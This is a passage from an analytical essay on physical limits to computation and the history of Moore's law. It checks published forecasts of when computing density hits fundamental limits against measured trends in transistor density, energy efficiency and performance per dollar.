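| Whole rack, in four-bit operations, not converted | Bremermann's limit | 116 | 174 | 232 | 290 |
| Whole rack, in 16-bit operations, not converted | Bremermann's limit | 119 | 179 | 238 | 298 |

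At 18 months per doubling, the shortest and longest waits in the table are 91 years apart. For the bare chip and Bremermann's limit, changing the doubling time from 18 months to two and a half years moves the date by 92 years. So the doubling time, the only input that forecasters usually copy from another source, matters as much as all the other choices in the table combined, including whether we count only the processor or a whole cabinet with its power supplies, and whether the final computer is a solid or a ball of radiation.

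### Lloyd's 250 years

Published estimates differ from these results and from one another, partly because they measure different gaps. Several are also inconsistent with their own stated inputs.

In the preprint of *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd put the doubling time at two years and the gap at forty orders of magnitude, from 10^10 operations per second for a laptop from around the year 2000 to roughly 10^50 at the limit. (The closing sentence also mistakenly lists 10^31 bits of memory for existing computers. That figure is for the ultimate laptop, and ordinary laptops had about 10^10.) Forty orders of magnitude are 133 doublings, which take 266 years at two years each, whereas Lloyd gave 250.

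The version that appeared in *Nature* had a different doubling time. As John Brockman quotes it in the introduction to Lloyd's *How Fast, How Small, and How Powerful?* (2001), an interview on the website Edge, computing power doubles every 18 months. At that rate, 133 doublings would take 199 years. For them to take exactly 250 years, each would have to take 1.88 years.

The 250-year figure probably comes from a passage in the middle of the paper, where Lloyd notes that the density of bits had risen from about one per square centimetre to one per square micrometre in fifty years, an improvement of 10^8. At that rate, an improvement of forty orders of magnitude takes 250 years. If this is how Lloyd got the figure, he applied the growth rate of memory density per unit of area to operations per second, and didn't use either of the doubling times given in the two versions.

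Lloyd gives two more rates in the interview. He says that the components of computers halve in size every year and a half or so, that computing power therefore doubles every two years or so, and that it had risen "by a factor of a million or more" in fifty years. A factor of a million is 20 doublings, so each took two and a half years, and at that pace forty orders of magnitude would take 332 years. Lloyd's remark that twice as many components fit into a box when they halve in size is true only if "size" means volume. If the length of a component halves, four times as many fit on a surface and eight times as many in a box. If length halved every 18 months, the number of components per litre would double every six months, and the 250 years would shrink to 66.

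The starting point is also uncertain. Lloyd says in the same interview that a one-gigahertz laptop performs between 10^10 and 10^12 operations per second, depending on how one counts. That range spans nearly seven doublings, or 10 to 13 years.

Lloyd's baseline is now 26 years old, so we can try to check the doubling rate. If a one-kilogram laptop did 10^10 operations per second in 2000 and a kilogram of Rubin rack does 1.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per second in 2026, computing per kilogram has doubled 17 times, or once every 18 months, which would match the assumed rate. On 32-bit numbers, the rack does only 6 × 10^12 operations per second per kilogram, which gives a doubling time of 2.8 years. This longer time is closer to a like-for-like comparison, because laptops of 2000 did not work with four-bit numbers. However, it still compares a portable computer with a cabinet, and Lloyd did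 not define an operation precisely enough to settle the doubling time.

### Levitin and Toffoli's 75 to 80 years

Lev Levitin, co-author of the Margolus–Levitin bound, and Tommaso Toffoli made a much shorter estimate. They calculated that a perfect quantum computer would perform 10^16 times as many operations per second, per unit of energy, as the fastest processors of the time. Physics Today's *The ultimate speed limit for computers* (2009) quotes Levitin's conclusion that Moore's law would reach this limit in about 75 to 80 years.

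A factor of 10^16 is 53 doublings, which would take 80 years at 18 months each. But the same article describes Moore's law as a doubling of speed every two years or so, and at that rate they would take 106 years. The article's evidence also supports the two-year rate. It reports that the fastest processor of 2009 was about 30 times as fast as a ten-year-old competitor, which is 4.9 doublings in ten years. The claim that processors would reach the limit "in less than a century" if they kept accelerating as before depends on the 18-month doubling time.

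The gap is 53 doublings here and 92 above, though the bounds are nearly the same, so the two calculations must use different energies. Levitin and Toffoli must have counted only the energy that the processor uses. If they had counted the energy in its mass, they would have found a factor far above 10^16, since even a 2026 chip is short by nearly 10^28. As a rough reconstruction, a processor that draws 100 watts at 3 gigahertz uses 3 × 10^-8 joules per clock cycle. The Margolus–Levitin bound allows a system with that much energy 2 × 10^26 steps per second, about 7 × 10^16 times the clock rate. This is within a factor of ten of their result.

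If this reconstruction is right, the limit falls as chips become more efficient, because the bound permits fewer steps per second when a processor uses less energy per cycle. The 53 doublings therefore measure how far a processor is from making the best use of the energy it consumes, and are a poor guide to how much computing could fit into a kilogram or a litre.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought the 75-year estimate was extremely optimistic. He told Physics Today that Moore's law would probably not hold for more than 20 years, which is enough time for 10 to 13 of the 53 doublings.

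### Krauss and Starkman's 600 years

*Universal Limits on Computation*, by the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman, derives the longest of these estimates from a limit on the total amount of computing instead of its rate. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, a civilisation can collect matter from only a limited region. The paper calculates that it could bring back at most 3.5 × 10^67 joules. The expansion also exposes every observer to faint radiation, so a computer cannot stay below a certain temperature without spending energy on cooling. At that temperature, processing one bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy. Dividing the total energy by the energy per bit gives a limit of 1.35 × 10^120 bits for all future computing.

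An increase by a factor of 1.35 × 10^120 takes 399 doublings, or 599 years at 18 months each. This agrees with the published limit of 600 years. However, Krauss and Starkman gave the doubling time as between 18 months and two years, and at two years each the doublings would take 798 years.

The count of 399 doublings starts from a single bit, but computers were far past that in 2004. One Rubin chip whose speed doubled at a steady rate would use up the total after about 307 doublings, which would take 460 years at 18 months each or 613 years at two years each. The second figure is close to the 600 years that 399 doublings would take at 18 months each, because the extra doublings from starting at one bit happen to offset the shorter doubling time.

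It is still a very loose upper limit. If all that energy were already available to one computer, the computer would reach Bremermann's limit on speed after about 269 doublings from Rubin, well before it had processed the permitted number of bits. Most of the energy is also out of reach, because it lies billions of light years away and even machines travelling at the speed of light could get no further than 600 light years in 600 years. Exponential growth therefore has to end within a few centuries even on assumptions this favourable. The estimate does not concern density, since it allows the computer to be any size.

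### Estimates from the size of a transistor

Limits on component size give much earlier dates. Powell (2008), in *The Quantum Limit to Moore's Law*, set the minimum size at the electron's Compton wavelength, h/mc = 0.00243 nanometres, where m is the electron's mass. Below this length, quantum uncertainty and relativity together make it impossible to say where an electron is. Powell was following a suggestion by Stephen Hawking, who named the speed of light and the atomic nature of matter when asked about the fundamental limits of microelectronics on a visit to Intel.

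The calculation also appeared in Russian, in Powell (2009), *Квантовое ограничение закона Мура*. It starts from transistors with a characteristic length of 45 nanometres in 2008. Shrinking them to 0.00243 nanometres is a factor of 18,500, or 14.2 halvings. Powell allowed two years for each halving, or 28 years in total, so Moore's law would end in 2036.

This treats length as if it were density, as Lloyd's remark about the box did. Halving the length doubles the density twice, so each halving should take four years. The 14.2 halvings then take 57 years, which moves the date from 2036 to about 2065. If density doubled every 18 months, the date would be around 2050.

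The end point is also doubtful, because the Compton wavelength is about a hundred times shorter than the distance between neighbouring atoms in silicon. Powell gave 2036 as the date only if the electron is the smallest component of a transistor and engineers overcome every other obstacle. Moore had told Powell privately that other atomic limits would keep semiconductors from approaching the quantum limit.

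Kumar (2015), in *Fundamental Limits to Moore's Law*, derived a larger minimum from the energy needed to handle one bit. The steps are short:

1. Writing a bit at room temperature takes at least kT ln 2, or about 0.017 electronvolts.
2. By the uncertainty relation, a change of energy that small needs at least 0.04 picoseconds.
3. An electron with that energy cannot fit into less than about 1.5 nanometres.
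4. At one device per square of that size, a square centimetre holds 4.7 × 10^13 devices.
5. If all of them switch as fast as possible, they give off 3.7 million watts per square centimetre, about 600 times as much as the surface of the Sun.

Kumar then adds tunnelling, in which an electron leaks through a barrier it doesn't have the energy to cross. A thinner barrier has to be higher to keep the two states of a bit apart, so the energy per bit rises steeply below about two nanometres. Cooling the chip does not help, because the refrigerator uses more energy than the chip saves. Putting Powell's length into the same formula, as Kumar invites readers to do, gives about 1.2 × 10^-16 joules per bit. That is about 43,000 times the Landauer limit, on a chip with 360,000 times as many devices per square centimetre as in step 4.

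Kumar expected the industry to reach these limits in 30 to 40 years, or between 2045 and 2055. Rubin has 2 × 10^10 transistors per square centimetre, on the area assumed above, which is 11 doublings below the limit of 4.7 × 10^13. Density would reach that limit in about 2049 if it doubled every two years, which is within Kumar's range, or in about 2043 if it doubled every 18 months. Markov's limit of one device per nanometre, applied to a flat chip, is only one doubling further.

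Today's chips are thus 11 doublings from the limit set by the smallest transistor and 92 from Bremermann's limit. If each device also switched faster, changing state every 0.04 picoseconds, computing per square centimetre would gain another 17 doublings on top of the 11, for 28 in all. But each square centimetre would then have to shed the 3.7 million watts from step 5. Rubin gives off at most about 150 watts per square centimetre, even counting all the power its share of the data centre draws.

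## Where did the 18-month doubling time come from?

The 18-month figure probably comes from David House, an Intel executive, who applied it to chip performance. Moore's own doubling times, one year and later two, were for the number of components on a chip. None of these figures measures density, and because chips were also getting larger, computing power per square millimetre of silicon grew more slowly than computing power per chip.

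### The one-year doubling of 1965

The first point on Moore's graph was a single transistor that Fairchild introduced in 1959. The last was a chip with about 60 components that was still in Fairchild's laboratory and not yet on sale, as Moore (2006) recalled in *Moore's Law at 40*. Going from one component to 64 takes six doublings, which over the six years from 1959 to 1965 gave Moore the rate of "a factor of two per year". Ten more years at that rate multiply 64 by 1,024 to give 65,536, about the 65,000 components he forecast.

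Microprocessor Report (2004) pointed out that the published numbers are slightly inconsistent. Annual doubling from the 50 components of 1965 gives 1,600 in 1970 and 51,200 in 1975, whereas Moore forecast 1,000 and 65,000. Starting from 64 components matches his 1975 figure but widens the gap for 1970. Moore did not mean the forecast to be exact. He argued that integrated circuits would become the cheapest way to buy electronics, and either a thousandfold or a two-thousandfold increase would have supported that argument.

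Moore calculated that manufacturers could already fit a transistor into a square two thousandths of an inch wide, which allows 250,000 components per square inch. At that density, 65,000 components need about a quarter of a square inch, so the forecast didn't require smaller transistors. Manufacturers would have to learn to pack components without wasting space between them, and to make larger chips with few enough defects.

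### Why Moore changed it to two years

Ten years later, the most complex chips were still close to the line. At one doubling a year, the number of components had grown about 65,000-fold since 1959. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, divided this growth among its causes.

The area of the largest chips had grown about 20-fold. Manufacturers had also narrowed the lines in their patterns from 25 micrometres in 1961 to 5 micrometres in 1975. The gaps between lines take up space too, so Moore averaged the widths of lines and gaps, and estimated that finer patterns had raised density 32-fold over the whole period. Together these two causes explain a 640-fold increase. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness". Designers had reduced the area that held no components, such as the barriers isolating components from each other, and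 had made the components almost as small as the line width allowed.

Because the growth factors multiply, the doublings add up:

| Cause | Growth from 1959 to 1975 | Doublings | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20-fold | 4.3 | 3.7 years |
| Finer lines | 32-fold | 5.0 | 3.2 years |
| Circuit and device cleverness | about 100-fold | 6.7 | 2.4 years |
| Components per chip (all of the above) | about 65,000-fold | 16 | 1 year |
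| Components per area (finer lines and cleverness) | about 3,300-fold | 11.7 | 1.4 years |

Making a chip larger adds components without increasing density, so even in the years when the number of components per chip doubled annually, the number per square millimetre took about 16 months to double.

Cleverness had contributed most, but Moore expected it to run out because designers can remove empty space only once. He was thinking of the charge-coupled device (CCD), a memory chip that stores bits as small packets of charge and passes them along a row of electrodes. The electrodes can sit as close together as the manufacturing process allows. The array needs no electrical contacts inside it, so it wastes almost no area. Moore thought better packing could improve on this by at most another factor of four, or two doublings.

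Moore rounded these figures to get a doubling time of two years. He recalled that cleverness had contributed nearly half of the progress and that he had called it half for simplicity. Removing half of the doublings turns one a year into one every two years. The unrounded figures leave 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 21 months. This is closer to 18 months than Moore's published forecast was, but it still depends on chips getting larger. With cleverness exhausted, only finer lines would raise density, which would double every 3.2 years.

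The growth in chip size was not a safe trend to extrapolate either. Moore said in 1975 that wafers, the discs of silicon that manufacturers cut into chips, had grown about as fast as the chips and would probably continue to grow. A colleague at Intel later told him that this implied a 57-inch wafer by 2000. The industry was then moving to wafers of about 12 inches.

Moore predicted the new rate correctly but expected it to begin too late. He thought annual doubling would continue until about 1980, because he knew Intel was developing several generations of CCD memory, each larger than the last. These chips proved so sensitive to radiation that a single alpha particle from the packaging material could wipe out several bits, and Intel never sold a second CCD memory product. The number of components began doubling every two years almost immediately. By 1980, the forecast included 2.5 more doublings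 than had occurred, which made it too high by a factor of nearly six.

### House's 18 months

In a 2005 interview with Engineer Live, Moore said that the doubling of computing power every 18 months "probably came from Dave House", who joined Intel in 1974 and later ran its microprocessor business. The attribution relies on Moore's memory, and he was not certain. Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law* dates the 18-month figure to around 1975 and adds that Moore never formally agreed to it.

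House started from Moore's two-year doubling of transistor counts. A chip with twice as many transistors can do about twice as much work at once. Smaller transistors also switch faster, and until about 2005 they did so without using more power per area (Dennard scaling). The chip's performance therefore grows faster than its transistor count. Doubling every 18 months means growing by a factor of 2^(24/18), or 2.52, over two years. The additional transistors supply a factor of 2, so faster switching must supply the remaining factor of 1.26. That requires transistors to become 26% faster every two years, or twice as fast every six years.

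Figures that Moore gave much later match this closely. Moore (1997), in *Keynote Transcript*, a talk at an Intel conference, said that the smallest features on a chip had been halving in size about every six years since 1959. If a transistor's switching time shrinks in proportion to its length, its speed doubles every six years, as House's figure requires. Halving the length also fits four times as many transistors into the same area, so density doubles every three years. Moore assumed as well that the leading processor would double in area over six years. In doublings per year, these rates add up as follows:

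transistors per chip = 1/3 (density) + 1/6 (chip area) = 1/2, or one doubling every two years

performance per chip = 1/2 (transistors) + 1/6 (speed) = 2/3, or one doubling every 18 months

performance per area = 1/3 (density) + 1/6 (speed) = 1/2, or one doubling every two years

A quarter of the growth in performance per chip therefore came from using more silicon. Anyone who forecasts computing density with the 18-month figure counts larger chips as denser ones. House's reasoning implies a two-year doubling time for a fixed area of silicon, and for a fixed volume if the chip's thickness and number of layers stay the same. This correction alone adds 46 years to the 92 doublings between Rubin and Bremermann's limit.

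The calculation is also simplified, because it assumes that twice as many transistors do twice as much work and leaves out improvements in design. Moore's example in the 1997 talk had clock speeds rising fivefold in six years, far more than the twofold gain from shrinking. Yet performance had grown more slowly than House's figure implies. Moore put the improvement in Intel's processors since its first, the 4004, at about 20,000-fold. That is 14.3 doublings between 1971 and 1997, or one every 22 months. Doubling every 18 months would have made them about 165,000 times better. Moore expected performance to double every 18 to 24 months over the next several years.

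### How a figure for performance became one for transistors

In a September 1997 interview, published by Scientific American as *Gordon E. Moore*, Moore said that he had predicted a change from doubling every year to doubling every two years, and added, "I never said 18 months". He gave the talk at the Intel conference on September 30. The speaker who introduced him joked that Moore had gone fishing in 1965 and let the number of fish he caught decide how many months it would take for the number of transistors on a chip to double. He caught 18. Even at Intel's own event, House's figure was being applied to the number of transistors, the quantity that Moore had counted.

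Later accounts made the same mistake without joking. Stanford eCorner's *Betting on the Future of Moore's Law* (2009), a page about a talk by Intel's former chairman Craig Barrett, describes the law as Moore's prediction that the number of transistors would double every 18 months. CIO's *Gordon Moore is still amazed at how Moore's Law shaped the tech industry*, a report on an event for the law's fiftieth anniversary, says that transistor density doubles every 18 months and infers that computing power advances at the same pace.

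This reverses House's argument, in which performance grows faster than the number of transistors. If density had doubled every 18 months while transistors doubled in speed every six years, the performance of a chip of constant size would have doubled about every 14 months.

Microprocessor Report instead attributes the figure to people who averaged Moore's 12 and 24 months to make the law fit the data. If so, 18 months referred to component counts from the beginning. The article doesn't say who did this or when, whereas Moore named both a person and a quantity, so House is the more likely origin. The averaging may still help explain why so many people found 18 months plausible for transistors. The article also notes that, with three intervals in circulation, people could choose whichever one suited their data or forecast.

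The article also compared the three versions with the chips of 2004. Starting from 50 components in 1965, a one-year doubling time predicts 27.4 trillion transistors, 18 months predicts 3.3 billion, and two years predicts 37 million. Intel's latest Pentium M, a laptop processor, had 170 million, and the newest Itanium 2, a server chip that cost $4,226, had 592 million. The 18-month prediction was 19 times the Pentium M's count and nearly 6 times the Itanium 2's. The article judged the two-year version about right, although its prediction was less than a quarter of the Pentium M's count. But Moore never proposed a two-year doubling for the years before 1975. In 1975 he expected annual doubling to continue until about 1980, followed by doubling every two years. Starting from 65,000 components in 1975, that gives about 8.5 billion transistors in 2004. Applying the two-year rate from 1975, when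 the slowdown actually came, gives about 1.5 billion, two and a half times the Itanium 2's count.

Hutter's 1.5 years and the 18 months in the *Nature* version of Lloyd's paper are therefore probably House's figure, attributed to Moore. Both refer to computing power, as House's did, but his was for a single chip, not a fixed amount of matter.

### The law as an industry target

Carver Mead, a professor at the California Institute of Technology, named Moore's law in the 1970s. Robert Noyce, who had founded Intel with Moore, brought it to a wide readership in 1977 with articles in *Science* and *Scientific American*. Noyce reused Moore's 1975 graph but changed its label. Moore had plotted only complex chips, those near the limit of what manufacturers could make, and had no points between 1965 and 1968 because no product on sale came close to that limit. Noyce's label mentioned only "circuit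 complexity", so readers could easily think that the graph covered chips in general and that the complexity of typical products had risen more steadily than it had.

Companies began to plan by the curve as more people came to trust it. Moore told Scientific American that the law had in one respect become "a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they had to stay on the curve to remain competitive and so put in the effort. He compared the business to selling land, since the price of finished silicon had stayed at roughly a billion dollars an acre for as long as he had worked in the industry. A company that fits twice as many transistors into the same area can therefore sell each one for half as much, while a company that is a generation late has higher costs and slower products.

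International competition made it riskier to fall behind schedule, because a late company would now lose customers to a competitor. Previously, if a few American companies ran late, the whole generation came late. Manufacturers of DRAM, the main working memory of computers, quadrupled the capacity of their chips with each generation. Moore thought that pointing out this pattern had helped Japanese companies more than anything else he ever did, because once they understood it, "they could multiply by four as well as any of us". From 1976 to 1979, Japan's government and five electronics companies ran a joint research programme to catch up with American manufacturers. For the 64-kilobit generation, most American companies tried to introduce techniques that they would need for the following one, and ran into delays. Japanese companies enlarged their existing 16-kilobit designs and reached the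 market almost two years earlier. By 1983 they had three-quarters of the world market.

No company could keep up with Moore's Law alone, since each relied on others for materials and manufacturing equipment. Lécuyer (2020), in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, argues that this is why Moore and his closest associates promoted the law so heavily and established a national and then an international roadmap. These shared plans set the direction and pace of new technology for the whole industry. Lécuyer describes the law as a tool Moore designed to drive innovation, sell chips and beat competitors, and credits it with helping Intel dominate the industry until the mid-2010s.

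Companies sped up once they noticed the pace of progress, which is the best evidence that the target affected the outcome. For decades, manufacturers had introduced a new generation of technology about every three years without planning to, and each generation doubled the density of components. Moore recalled that when companies recognised this pattern, they began to introduce generations every two years to get ahead of one another. Features then shrank faster, which Moore attributed to awareness of the trend.

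A target like this can focus effort, but it can't make a technology work. Intel had planned several generations of CCD memory, but radiation from the packaging ended those plans. The effect also does little to support an 18-month doubling time, because manufacturers followed a schedule in which each generation of technology had twice the density of the last, with a new generation every three years and later every two.

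## How fast has chip density grown, by each measure?

Between 1971 and 2020, transistor density doubled about every two and a half years. That is slower than the two-year doubling of transistors per chip, and much slower than an 18-month doubling. Growth in density has since slowed further. Chips launched since 2020 imply a doubling time of about four to seven years, and the largest manufacturer's announced processes up to 2029 imply about ten years. Computations per joule and operations per dollar have grown faster than density.

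| Quantity | Data | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | average microprocessor | 1971–2021 | 2.0 years |
| Transistors per chip | NVIDIA's leading AI processor | 2022–2026 | 1.9 years |
| Transistors per area | dense microprocessors | 1971–2020 | 2.5 years |
| Transistors per area | NVIDIA's leading AI processor | 2022–2026 | 4.0 years |
| Computations per joule | computers in general | about 1950–2000 | 1.57 years |
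| Computations per joule | computers in general | after 2000 | 2.6 years |
| Operations per second per dollar | AI chips sold | 2023–2025 | 1.7 years |

### Transistors per area

Growth in density is easy to confuse with growth in the number of transistors per chip. A 2021 analysis of transistor density and AI progress reported that density grew more than 30-million-fold over 50 years and doubled every 2.5 years, but these figures contradict each other. Thirty million is about 2^24.8, so that much growth requires doubling about every two years. Doubling every 2.5 years gives 20 doublings in 50 years, or only about a million-fold growth.

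Individual chips confirm the 2.5-year doubling time and contradict the 30-million figure. Intel's 4004 of 1971 had 2,250 transistors on 12 square millimetres, or 188 per square millimetre. Apple's M1 of 2020 had 16 billion on 119 square millimetres, or 134 million per square millimetre. Density therefore grew by a factor of about 717,000, which is 19.5 doublings in 49 years, or one every 2.5 years. The average number of transistors per microprocessor did grow about 25-million-fold over the same half-century, so the analysis may have reported growth in the count as growth in density.

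The analysis also concluded that density had stayed very close to its trend line and had not slowed. A straight line fits the 50-year record well, but the growth rate varied considerably from one decade to the next. The table compares processors that were among the densest of their time.

| Period | Chips compared | Transistors per square millimetre | Doublings | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
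| 1971–1979 | Intel 4004, Motorola 68000 | 188 to 1,550 | 3.0 | 2.6 years |
| 1979–1990 | Motorola 68000, Motorola 68040 | 1,550 to 7,900 | 2.4 | 4.7 years |
| 1990–2000 | Motorola 68040, Intel Pentium III | 7,900 to 263,000 | 5.1 | 2.0 years |
| 2000–2010 | Intel Pentium III, six-core Intel Core i7 | 263,000 to 4.9 million | 4.2 | 2.4 years |
| 2010–2020 | six-core Intel Core i7, Apple M1 | 4.9 million to 134 million | 4.8 | 2.1 years |
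| 2020–2023 | Apple M1, Apple A17 | 134 million to 183 million | 0.4 | 6.7 years |

These rates depend on the choice of chips. The 1990s look fast partly because designers moved cache, a small and fast memory, onto the processor, and memory packs transistors more tightly than logic does. Within about a year, the Pentium III went from 74,000 transistors per square millimetre to 263,000. The move from a 250-nanometre manufacturing process to a 180-nanometre one accounts for a factor of about 1.9, and much of the rest came from a large cache on the chip.

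The row for the 2010s compares a desktop processor with a laptop chip from a different designer. Following only NVIDIA's large graphics and AI processors avoids that problem. They had about 309,000 transistors per square millimetre in 2000, 6.1 million in 2010 and 65.6 million in 2020. NVIDIA's Rubin has about 196 million, if its two main pieces of silicon are as large as a lithography machine can print. The doubling time was 2.3 years in the 2000s and 2.9 years in the 2010s, and has been 3.8 years since 2020. Rubin's package also contains two smaller input-output chips. If NVIDIA's transistor count includes them, Rubin's density is lower and the latest doubling time is longer.

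Density also grows in steps. NVIDIA's largest chips of 2016, 2017 and 2018 all had about 25 million transistors per square millimetre. In January 2019, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Moore's law had slowed to a few percent a year and was finished. The company's next large AI chip, in 2020, was two and a half times as dense as the one from 2017. Two or three years of data are too few to show that density has stopped growing, and this also applies to the last row of the table.

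The H100 of 2022 had 80 billion transistors and Rubin has 336 billion, so the count doubled about every 1.9 years, slightly faster than Moore's two-year rate. But Rubin has about twice as much silicon, so density doubled only once in those four years.

### Why node names mislead

Manufacturers name each process node as if the name were a length. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for NVIDIA and Apple, calls its recent nodes N3 and N2, for 3 and 2 nanometres. The next two, A16 and A14, are named in ångströms, or tenths of a nanometre. No part of the transistor has these dimensions. In the industry's roadmap, the "3 nm" node had lines and gaps 12 nanometres wide, and this width was projected to shrink to 8 nanometres by the "1.5 nm" node of 2028. If the names were real lengths, going from 3 nanometres to 1.5 would quadruple density, but going from 12 nanometres to 8 allows only a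 2.25-fold increase.

In 2015 Apple had Samsung and TSMC make the same phone chip, the A9, which allows a direct test of whether process names reflect size. Samsung used its 14-nanometre process and TSMC its 16-nanometre one. If the chip's dimensions scaled with those lengths, Samsung's version would have had 23% less area than TSMC's. It had 8% less, at 96 square millimetres against 104.5.

The error grows over several generations. NVIDIA's large processors went from a 28-nanometre process in 2012 to a "4 nm" one in 2022. Squaring the ratio of the names gives a 49-fold increase in density, but density actually rose about eightfold. A forecaster who used node names as lengths would have counted 5.6 doublings in ten years instead of three.

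Chips made on the same process can also have very different densities. On TSMC's 7-nanometre process, an AMD accelerator from 2020 had 34 million transistors per square millimetre, NVIDIA's A100 had 66 million and Apple's A13 phone chip had 86 million. The highest is 1.3 doublings above the lowest. Part of this gap comes from the mix of circuits on each chip, since logic, memory and analog circuits (which handle continuous signals) have different densities.

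To give customers a single figure, TSMC advertises the density of an imaginary chip that is 50% logic, 30% SRAM (the memory used for caches) and 20% analog, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils 1.4nm technology*. Suppose that a new process doubles the density of logic and leaves the other circuits unchanged, and that the percentages refer to area. The same design then takes up

0.5/2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.75

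of its former area. Its density has risen by only a third, although the manufacturer could truthfully say that logic density had doubled.

### The newest processes

TSMC (2025) announced that A14 would increase logic density by more than 20% over N2, and elsewhere TSMC gives a gain of about 20% in chip density. If logic density rose by exactly 20% and nothing else shrank, the mixed chip would be only 9% denser. For both statements to hold, either memory and analog circuits must shrink nearly as much as logic, or logic density must rise by well over 20%.

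The table converts TSMC's advertised gains into doubling times. TSMC compares A16 with N2P, a refined version of N2, so the calculation assumes that N2P and N2 are equally dense.

| Step | Start of production | Advertised gain in density | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| N3E to N2 | late 2023 to late 2025 | at least 1.15-fold | at most 10 years |
| N2 to A16 | late 2025 to late 2026 (planned) | 1.07- to 1.10-fold | 7 to 10 years |
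| N2 to A14 | 2025 to 2028 (planned) | about 1.2-fold | 11 years |
| A14 to A13 | 2028 to 2029 (planned) | 1.06-fold | 11 years |

TSMC (2026) promises that A13 will take up 6% less area than A14, which is a density gain of 6.4% (1/0.94). Density would then rise by about 28% from N2 in 2025 to A13 in 2029. Over the same four years, doubling every two years would quadruple density, and doubling every 18 months would raise it more than sixfold.

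Designers can also improve their layouts, so advertised gains may understate what they eventually achieve, but recent phone chips show the same slowdown. Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5, from 2025, has 24 billion transistors on 126.2 square millimetres, or about 190 million per square millimetre. That density is only 4% higher than that of Apple's A17, a "3 nm" chip like the Snapdragon, from two years earlier.

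Intel advertises its 18A process, which entered production in 2025, as up to 30% denser than Intel 3 from the year before. If about 18 months separate the two, density would double in about four years at that rate. Samsung announced a 5% reduction in area from its 3-nanometre process to its 2-nanometre one, which is less than a tenth of a doubling. TechInsights, which analyses chips by taking them apart, estimated in 2025 that the densest logic circuits have about 313 million transistors per square millimetre on TSMC's N2, 238 million on Intel's 18A and 231 million on Samsung's 2-nanometre process. These figures are for logic alone, so complete chips will be less dense.

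Production dates are approximate too. TSMC scheduled volume production on N2 to start in late 2025, but the first revenue from it came in the second quarter of 2026, according to *TSMC 2Q26 profit surges 77% to a record on AI demand* (Li, 2026). *台積財報速評》Q3優於財測！2奈米占比衝8% 毛利率下滑有原因* (蘇, 2026) reported that N2's share of TSMC's wafer revenue rose from 3% in that quarter to 8% in the next. For A14, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in October 2026 that trial production would begin in 2027 and volume production in 2028. A one-year delay would lengthen the implied doubling time from 11 years to 15.

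### Computations per joule

In 2010 the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey and colleagues found that the number of computations per joule had doubled about every 1.57 years for roughly half a century. An exponential curve accounted for more than 98% of the variation in the data, and the trend is now known as Koomey's law. Its doubling time of about 19 months is close to the 18 months that forecasters attribute to Moore.

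Koomey and Samuel Naffziger re-examined the data in 2016 and found that after 2000 the doubling time had lengthened to about 2.6 years, as smaller transistors stopped bringing the same savings in power. Over a decade, doubling every 1.57 years multiplies efficiency by 83, and doubling every 2.6 years multiplies it by only 14. (Koomey's own comparison, 100-fold against 16-fold, uses rounded times of 1.5 and 2.5 years.)

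Some products have improved faster than the average. AMD reported that its mobile processors became 31.7 times as efficient between 2014 and 2020, a doubling every 1.2 years. That figure is for typical use, in which a laptop is idle much of the time. Because it includes power saved while the processor is doing little, it is a poor guide to a machine that computes continuously.

The energy efficiency of AI chips has grown at a rate between Koomey's two. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the efficiency of leading chips had doubled every two years, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still puts the improvement at roughly 40% a year. Both suggest that the 2.7-year doubling time in Epoch AI's overview of AI chips is too long. The most efficient chips in the 2024 data, both measured on 16-bit numbers, were Meta's MTIA, at 2.1 × 10^12 operations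 per joule, and NVIDIA's H100, at 1.4 × 10^12. The efficiency of complete AI supercomputers has grown more slowly, by about 34% a year, or a doubling every 2.4 years.

Energy efficiency limits computing density because chips produce heat. If cooling can remove only a fixed number of watts per litre, operations per second per litre cannot grow faster than operations per joule, no matter how many transistors fit in the litre.

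### Operations per second, per chip and per dollar

Epoch AI's 18-month doubling time for performance per chip depends partly on shorter numbers and specialised circuits. With numbers kept at 16 bits, performance grew by 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years. Further gains came from new number formats and from tensor cores, which are circuits dedicated to the matrix multiplications that AI models require. Designers can add such circuits only once, and numbers cannot become shorter than one bit, so neither source of growth can last for dozens of doublings.

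Epoch AI has recently measured performance per dollar differently. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it divided the total performance of all the chips sold, across 24 models, by what buyers spent on them, adjusted for inflation. It measured performance as operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits, so that doubling the rate by halving the length would not count as progress. A curve fitted to the 12 quarters shows growth of 49% a year, or a doubling every 1.7 years, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives the same rate.

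This is faster than the 2.5 years in Epoch AI's overview, but three years is a short period and growth was uneven. Until mid-2024, performance per dollar rose only 6% a year. It then roughly doubled within a year as buyers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. The fitted curve gives weight to this late jump. The endpoints alone, 5.6 × 10^11 and 1.4 × 10^12 bit operations per second per dollar, give a factor of 2.5 in 2.75 years, or a doubling every 2.1 years.

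A longer comparison supports the faster rate. NVIDIA's GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and performs about 200 times as well, so performance per dollar is about 37 times as high. That is 5.2 doublings in nine years, or one every 1.7 years. Performance per chip doubled every 1.2 years over the same period. This is close to the 1.08 years that an older comparison by Epoch AI lists for "Huang's law", the claim that NVIDIA's chips improve faster than Moore's law. The same comparison lists 2.32 years for the performance per dollar of general-purpose processors.

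Prices include profit margins as well as costs. Google's TPU v6e gives about 3.6 × 10^12 bit operations per second per dollar, more than double the average for late 2025. Some of that advantage comes from the method, because Google did not sell this chip and Epoch AI used Google's cost of obtaining it, while NVIDIA's prices include NVIDIA's margin. If NVIDIA halved its prices, its chips' performance per dollar would double without any change in the hardware.

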